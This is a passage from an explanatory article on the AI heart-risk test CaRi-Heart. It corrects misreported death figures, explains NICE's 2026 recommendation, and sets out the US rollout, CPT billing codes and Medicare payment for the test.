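LBC also reported that using the test for a year, on about 300,000 scans, could lead to 7,740 fewer cardiac deaths. That figure is 129 multiplied by 60. Infobae's *Reino Unido probará una IA que podría anticipar un infarto* (2026) said that the test could prevent this many deaths each year, but they would be spread over the 30 years after the scans, an average of 258 a year. Adevărul's *Riscul de infarct poate fi estimat cu până la 10 ani înainte*, drawing on the BBC, correctly explained that the 7,740 covers the patients' lifetimes.

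It is also implausible that the 7,740 figure is annual. CAD causes about 63,000 deaths a year in the UK, so preventing 7,740 of them would mean eliminating about one in eight almost at once. The yearly benefit could approach that number only if the model is right and England tested 300,000 new people every year for decades.

Other published estimates differ a good deal. The University of Oxford's *AI tool could help thousands avoid fatal heart attacks* (2023) gave the researchers' earlier estimate of over 20% fewer heart attacks and 8% fewer cardiac deaths and strokes among people tested. The published model predicts 11% fewer heart attacks, 12% fewer cardiac deaths and 4% fewer strokes. Caristo Diagnostics' *New Study* (2024), which announced the same model, claimed that CaRi-Heart could save nearly 1,000 lives a year in the UK, about an eighth of the yearly figure in some of the 2026 coverage.

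### Why NICE said no in 2023 and yes in 2026

In 2023, NICE recommended CaRi-Heart only for research. Its committee accepted that the test predicted cardiac risk better than a model based on traditional risk factors. But it was unclear what treatment a result should lead to, and there were no data on whether patients did better after the test. Caristo had not set an NHS price, and NICE thought the total cost could be substantial.

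NICE asked for research on four questions. By November 2025, it had new evidence on three of them.

| Question from 2023 | Evidence by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| How well does the test predict risk in UK patients? | The ORFAN results, and confidential results for different demographic groups |
| Does it change doctors' decisions? | The 744-patient survey |
| What would it cost the NHS? | The Tsiachristas model, and a budget estimate rising from £2.8 million in the first year to £30.2 million in the fifth |
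| Do patients have better outcomes? | No direct evidence |

NICE had already said that it might not need direct evidence on outcomes. The committee would have preferred a study that used CaRi-Heart to choose treatment and followed patients long enough for a reduction in cardiac events or deaths to appear. Because that would be difficult, it agreed to accept "linked evidence", which combines the accuracy of the test, the changes in prescribing and the known effects of the drugs, as the Tsiachristas model does.

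The new evidence led NICE to reopen the question. Its published timetable listed committee meetings for August and October 2026. Adevărul reported that the guidance came out on 2 December. According to Infobae, NICE now recommends CaRi-Heart for all patients in England who have a CCTA after chest pain.

Press reports of the decision do not explain how the committee weighed the missing outcome data. By then the pilot had added evidence about prescribing, but no report mentions a study showing that patients live longer. In March, NICE had also noted that doctors still had no established guidelines for using the results.

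As it introduces the test, the NHS could now run the missing study of whether CaRi-Heart helps patients live longer. The budget estimate assumed a gradual rollout, with 2% of eligible scans going through CaRi-Heart in the first year and 20% in the fifth. If the NHS chose at random which hospitals started first, researchers could use national records to compare deaths between the early and late groups.

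## Who can get the test in the United States, and who pays?

The FDA's authorization lets Caristo sell CaRi-Heart in the United States, but each hospital decides whether to buy it and each insurer decides whether to pay for it. No single American body can do what NICE did in England, where its recommendation opened the test to NHS patients who have a CCTA after chest pain.

### The launch so far

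Caristo was still building its US sales operation when the authorization came. On 23 July 2026, Caristo Diagnostics (2026) announced David Vort as its chief commercial officer. Vort had held the same job for ten years at iRhythm Technologies, which makes wearable heart monitors. Six days later, the company said it would launch CaRi-Heart in the third quarter and expand in the fourth.

By 24 August the test was "in clinical use in the U.S.", according to Caristo's chief executive, Steve Deitsch (Caristo Diagnostics, 2026), but that could mean one clinic or many. No US hospital seems to have announced that it offers CaRi-Heart, and no US patient count seems to be public, so there is no good way yet to judge how widely doctors use it. No US price seems to be public either.

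In April, Caristo Diagnostics (2026) already listed hospitals, imaging centers, physician practices and self-pay clinics among its US customers, when it could sell only CaRi-Plaque there for patient care. A hospital that sends Caristo its scans for plaque analysis could probably add CaRi-Heart, which uses the same images, with little extra work. Self-pay clinics may be the easiest market because their patients don't need an insurer's approval.

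### Why most people without symptoms can't get it

Most patients can get CaRi-Heart only if a doctor has already ordered a CCTA for chest pain or breathlessness. They don't need a second scan. A doctor could also request the analysis for an archived scan, if the FDA's indications allow it, but the result would describe the fat as it was on the day of the scan.

People without symptoms rarely have a CCTA. The scan exposes patients to X-rays and requires an injection of contrast dye, and many patients also take a drug to slow the heart for sharper images. Doctors accept these drawbacks when they need to explain a symptom. In people without symptoms, the scan finds serious disease less often, and insurers seldom pay for it.

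A person without symptoms can still pay for a CCTA at a preventive clinic. Caristo is running a study in roughly this setting with Biograph, a health-check company. AuntMinnie reported that the study would initially enroll 100 people without symptoms, beginning in October 2025. Participants must be clinically eligible members of Biograph's "Black Tier", so they already pay for preventive health services and are probably wealthier and more attentive to their health than most Americans.

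The study can show how often such people have high FAI-Scores, and how many of those with high scores have no visible plaque. Even these results will be hard to interpret, because the score's percentiles compare Biograph members with patients whose doctors had ordered a CCTA. If 25 of the 100 members were above the 75th percentile in the left anterior descending artery, the same share as in that group, hidden inflammation might be common in people who feel well, or the score might not distinguish them from people with chest pain. The sample is also small, so 25 in 100 would be consistent with a true share from about 18% to 34%.

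A study of 100 members is too small to show whether the score predicts deaths in healthy people. If the members had the same risk as the ORFAN patients with a calcium score of zero, about one would die of cardiovascular disease in seven years, and about four would have MACE. The reported plan also doesn't mention a comparison group, which researchers would need to find out whether members benefit from the result.

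### How a hospital bills for the test

American hospitals and doctors bill insurers with CPT codes (Current Procedural Terminology), which the American Medical Association (AMA) publishes. For a typical patient with chest pain, billing would work roughly like this:

1. The hospital performs the CCTA and bills for it under the scan's own code.
2. Caristo analyzes the images, presumably for a fee that the hospital pays.
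3. A doctor interprets the result and writes a report, which the CaRi-Heart codes require.
4. The hospital adds the CaRi-Heart code to its claim.
5. The insurer decides whether it covers the analysis for this patient and, if so, how much to pay.
6. The patient pays any remaining share.

Two CPT codes apply to CaRi-Heart. Their official descriptions, given in Caristo Diagnostics' *American Medical Association Published CPT Code for Caristo's Coronary Inflammation Detection Technology* (2025), both begin "Noninvasive assessment of cardiac risk derived from augmentative software analysis of perivascular fat". Code 0992T is for an analysis without a concurrent CT scan of the heart, and 0993T is for one with a concurrent scan. Both include the patient's clinical factors and a report by a physician or another qualified professional.

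RACmonitor, a publication on medical billing, gives an example of billing with 0993T. A patient with obesity, high blood pressure and a history of smoking has a CCTA, and software analyzes the fat immediately afterward. The scan shows plaque but no obstructive disease, the FAI is high, and the cardiologist recommends stronger treatment. The hospital bills 0993T as an add-on to the scan. AAPC's *CPT® 0992T* describes 0992T as the code for an analysis that does not accompany a heart CT, which would fit the analysis of an archived scan.

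The descriptions don't name CaRi-Heart or mention inflammation, so a competitor that estimates risk from the same fat could use the same codes.

### What a Category III code does and does not mean

Both codes belong to Category III, which the AMA uses to track new services. The codes let a hospital put the test on a claim and let insurers count how often doctors use it, but they don't require anyone to pay. They are meant to be temporary, as Cardiovascular Business' *New Category I CPT code issued for AI-enabled coronary plaque analysis software* notes. To qualify for Category I, which is for established services, a service needs any FDA authorization the law requires, wide use among doctors, and published evidence that it works.

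A Category III code does not validate a test for routine care, though Frank Cheng, then Caristo's chief executive, called the codes "a major validation that AI-powered coronary inflammation analysis belongs in routine care" when the company announced them. The AMA's panel approved the codes in February 2025, about seven months before the FDA received Caristo's De Novo request. When the codes took effect on 1 January 2026, American doctors could still use CaRi-Heart only for research.

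A service can move from Category III to Category I codes, as plaque analysis did. In January 2026, a single Category I code, 75577, replaced its four Category III codes, 0623T to 0626T, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Coding Corner Overview of New CPT Codes For 2026* (2025). The new code covers CaRi-Plaque, which the FDA cleared in 2025, and competing products.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays hospitals $950.50 for each analysis billed under code 75577 in 2026. AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis* puts the rate for physician offices and imaging centers at over $1,000. Medicare patients without extra insurance usually owe 20% of the hospital rate, or about $190.

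### Does Medicare pay for CaRi-Heart?

It is unclear whether Medicare's 2026 or 2027 rules set a rate for 0992T or 0993T. The T means that both are Category III codes, which can still have a rate. Medicare already pays hospitals separately for some Category III software, according to rates collected by the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026).

| Software service | Code | Hospital rate, 2026 | Proposed for 2027 |
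|---|---|---|---|
| Plaque analysis from CCTA | 75577 | $950.50 | $950.50 |
| Estimate of coronary blood flow from CCTA | 75580 | $877.34 | $850.50 |
| Measurement of tissue characteristics on CT | 0721T, 0722T | $650.50 | $650.50 |
| Measurement of brain tissue and lesions on MRI | 0865T, 0866T | $243.77 | $250.50 |

Software fits poorly into Medicare's hospital payment system, which groups services with similar costs. A hospital can total the staff time, equipment and supplies that go into a scan, but most of the cost of an algorithm is a license fee that the vendor sets. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed a temporary solution. It would label 36 billing codes "Software as a Medical Service" and move 21 of them, at close to their 2026 rates, into "new technology" groups, which are price bands for services that don't yet fit elsewhere.

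The list of 36 codes includes the assessment of cardiac risk from perivascular fat, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). CMS therefore regards the assessment as medical software, but does not necessarily pay for it separately. Some codes on the list are "conditionally packaged," which means Medicare generally pays nothing extra for the software when the hospital bills it alongside another service, such as a scan. CMS proposed no change to those codes.

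If Medicare packaged 0993T, hospitals would get no separate payment for it, because that code always accompanies a scan. If Caristo charged a hospital $800 per analysis (an invented figure) and Medicare paid as much as it does for plaque analysis, the hospital would have about $150 left towards its own costs. If Medicare packaged the code, the hospital would lose the full $800 on every Medicare patient. The hospital might do better with 0992T, because it could bill separately for analyzing an older scan.

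CMS also asked whether it should pay less for software when a hospital bills several procedures together. Discoveries in Health Policy points out that this could matter a lot for tools that doctors use alongside imaging. A discount would affect any hospital that ran both CaRi-Plaque and CaRi-Heart on one scan, the combination Caristo promotes.

CMS released the final rule on 4 November, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026). Vektor Medical (2026) announced that CMS had placed 0897T, another Category III code for heart software, in a new technology group. The company's software locates the source of an abnormal heart rhythm. Medicare could previously include payment for the software in the payment for the procedure that treats the abnormal rhythm, but from January hospitals can receive a separate payment. This makes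 a separate rate for CaRi-Heart more plausible, but CMS may have treated the two products differently.

### A rate is not the same as coverage

Even when a service has a payment rate, Medicare pays only if it covers the service for that patient. Vektor Medical included this warning in its own announcement. The law generally limits Medicare coverage to services that are "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. If no national policy exists, the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims decide what meets that standard.

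Medicare might not cover CaRi-Heart because the FDA limits this type of device to preventive care, and Medicare covers preventive services mainly when they fall under specific benefits, such as periodic cholesterol tests. A Medicare contractor might still accept CaRi-Heart as part of the work-up for chest pain, since the patient had a medical reason for the scan. This would be much harder to argue for someone without symptoms.

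Private insurers write their own policies. Aetna, Humana, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare all cover plaque analysis, according to a statement by Elucid, a competitor of Caristo, in AuntMinnie's *Elucid anticipates broader adoption of coronary plaque analysis*. It is unclear whether any of them covers CaRi-Heart. A policy on 75577 would not extend to 0992T or 0993T, because those codes describe a different service. Caristo would have had good reason to mention a major insurer if one had signed up, but its announcement of the authorization cited the two codes without naming any insurer that would pay for them.

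A patient whose insurer refuses to cover CaRi-Heart may have to pay the full price or go without the test. Medicare's rate for plaque analysis is probably a better guide to that price than the figures in the British cost-effectiveness study, because Caristo sells plaque analysis and CaRi-Heart to the same hospitals.

### Guidelines and the route to wider coverage

Insurers often consult professional guidelines when deciding whether a test is medically necessary or still experimental. Neither the 2021 American guideline on chest pain nor the 2023 guideline on chronic coronary disease recommends measuring pericoronary fat. Both were published before the main ORFAN results and the FDA's decision, so the lack of a recommendation isn't a judgment on CaRi-Heart. But a doctor appealing an insurer's refusal could not cite either guideline to support the test.

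Cardiologists have supported the payment reforms more clearly. In comments to CMS on 25 August, ACC (2026) backed the plan to put medical software into new technology groups and asked the agency to keep the higher payment rates for CCTA. Those rates matter to Caristo because a hospital that does few CCTAs has few patients to test. However, the comments were about how Medicare should pay for software in general, not whether doctors should measure the fat.

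A Category I code would probably make coverage easier to get, but the AMA wants evidence of wide use first, and hospitals may hesitate to use a test that nobody pays for. The process is also slow. The AMA's panel approved a Category I code for Vektor's type of software in October 2026, but Vektor doesn't expect it to take effect until January 2028, so CaRi-Heart is unlikely to have a Category I code before then. Meanwhile, some Americans may get the analysis through research, such as the CARE-CCTA study at community clinics.
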